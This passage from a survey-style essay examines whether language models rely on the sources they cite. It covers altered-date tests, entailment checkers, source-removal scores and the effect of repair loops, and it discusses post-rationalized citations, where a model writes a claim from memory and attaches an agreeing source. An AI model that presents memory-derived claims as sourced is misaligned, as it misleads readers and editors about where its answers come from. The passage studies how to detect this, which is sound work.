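These rates depend on how believable the false date is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the lower figure is probably closer to how often the model ignores its sources in ordinary use. An early version of the test left the original dates in passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

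Abbas and colleagues found that entailment models couldn't tell which claims a writer had made from memory. Four entailment models, each tested on the answers of six writers, ranked a claim from memory as less supported than one from the passages 53% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that support checks can't detect this failure, because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with it. That is true of ordinary documents, but it doesn't explain this result, because the checkers read altered passages that no longer contained the remembered number. A good checker should have rejected most of the claims from memory. The experiment mainly shows that these entailment models overlook wrong dates.

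A better signal was how much the passages changed the model's certainty at the number itself, which ranked the two kinds of claims correctly 79% of the time on average. But this measures whether the model could produce the number without the passages more than whether it used them. A model may still take a fact from the source when it could have produced it unaided. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the tested numbers without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those.

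The signal is also too weak for most loops to act on. If missing a claim from memory is c times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound citation, flagging helps only when:

share of flags that are right > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If a false flag is as bad as a miss, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right, and the best result was 45%. If a miss is three times as bad, more than 25% must be right. With that weighting, flagging reduced the weighted total of mistakes by 32% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by 7% or less for the other five models.

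#### Removing a source

A third test removes one source at a time and reruns the model. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) scores each source by how much the answer's wording and citations change without it. In its worked example, one cited source had little influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. But the score can't distinguish a new fact from a paraphrase, and it normally labels at least half of the sources as influential. With ten sources, the test takes 11 runs per question, so Faizan and Alharthi left it out of their evaluation on 7,405 questions. *CiteShade* (2026) uses a similar test to check finished answers, but it misses many cases where the answer didn't come from the cited source.

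Removing a source can also fail to show that the writer used it. If the news report and the town history both give the date the Aldmouth bridge closed, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, even if the writer used the one removed. Changing the date in both would avoid this problem. SelfCite's training signal, which is also based on removing text, has the same weakness when sources overlap.

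### What repairs do to reliance

No published experiment appears to measure the writer's reliance on its cited sources before and after a checking loop. Goo and colleagues tested re-citing, and Saxena and colleagues tested citing after writing, but neither group measured reliance. The effects of repair on reliance therefore have to be inferred.

Suppose a draft has 20 cited claims. The writer took nine from the cited sources. Another three are post-rationalized, meaning the writer produced them from memory and attached citations that support them. The other eight are unsupported. A checker that keeps 80% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones can't tell the first two groups apart. After it deletes the rest, on average 7.2 claims from the sources, 2.4 post-rationalized claims and 1.6 unsupported claims remain. The share of claims that are supported rises from 60% to 86%, but the share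 that are post-rationalized also rises, from 15% to 21%.

The other repairs differ mainly in whether the writer sees the source before it writes the final sentence.

| Repair or method | Likely effect on reliance |
|---|---|
| Re-cite to a passage the writer had already read | May restore the true source, or attach one that merely agrees |
| Re-cite to a passage found afterwards | None, because the writer hadn't seen it |
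| Rewrite to match the source | Good evidence of reliance if the facts change |
| Write only from verified evidence | Makes reliance likelier, but the writer can still use its memory |
| Let a program insert the figures from the evidence | Guarantees that those figures came from the evidence |

Re-citing can therefore raise the support rate even when the writer didn't use the newly cited source. Wallat and colleagues call citations found by a separate search after writing unfaithful by design. But if the Aldmouth writer took the detail about the cracked girders from the inspection report and cited the town history by mistake, changing the citation to the report would name the source the writer used.

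A rewrite can provide better evidence that the writer used the source. If the writer first claims that traffic rose by a third, then reads the cited survey and changes the figure to a tenth, the new figure almost certainly came from the survey. A rewrite that changes only the phrasing doesn't provide this evidence, and neither does writing from verified notes if the writer already knew what they contain.

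The whole system can also, in a sense, rely on a source even if the writer didn't. Suppose the writer produces the rust fact correctly from memory and the checker confirms it against the handbook. A good loop would have rejected the claim if the handbook had contradicted it, so the claim's survival depended on the handbook. Changing facts in the sources and rerunning the whole loop would test this. If 8.2% of claims repeated the old fact, as with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the checker had the error rates above, about 2.2% of the surviving claims would still repeat it. A checker that overlooks wrong dates would catch far fewer of these claims. This kind of reliance makes a claim more trustworthy, but it doesn't explain why the writer made it.

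The closest experiment tested explanations, not citations. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) ask a model for an answer and an explanation, remove the parts of the question that the explanation doesn't identify as an influence, and ask again. They measured the correlation between how much each part of the question affected the answer and how often the explanation identified it as an influence. On questions with a misleading hint, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. A citation loop could similarly remove uncited passages and have the writer answer again. Those passages could then no longer influence the answer, but the writer's memory still could.

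### Whether reliance matters to the reader

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that support an output from sources that led the model to produce it. They argue that some uses, such as drafting legal documents, need both.

Someone who only wants to confirm that salt air speeds up rust needs the first kind. The handbook is equally good evidence whether the writer read it before or after writing the sentence, and people often look up a reference for something they already know. Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce. That seems too strong, because whether a text supports a claim doesn't depend on how the writer arrived at it.

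Still, post-rationalization can mislead this reader. A writer that looks for agreement may pass over a source that disagrees, as when RARR's search for a claim about peaches found a page that repeated the mistake. The reader then confirms the claim against a source selected because it agrees. Wallat and colleagues add that in law and medicine, readers may struggle to judge whether a complex document supports a claim, so it helps to know that the model used the document. They did not test how misleading citations affect readers' trust.

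Whether the writer relied on the source matters much more to someone who wants to know why the model made a claim. Suppose the Aldmouth council corrects its traffic survey, and an editor replaces the old version with the new one. The editor can expect the traffic claim to change only if the writer used the survey. If the figure came from memory, the citation points to the wrong cause, and the editor has to fix the problem elsewhere.

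Wallat and colleagues suggest leaving such claims uncited or naming "model memory" as the source. But the handbook gives the first reader a useful way to check the claim, so it would be better to keep the link and label it as supporting evidence found afterwards. A loop can do this reliably for citations it adds itself, because it can record when it found each source. It would need one of the tests above for citations the writer chose while drafting.
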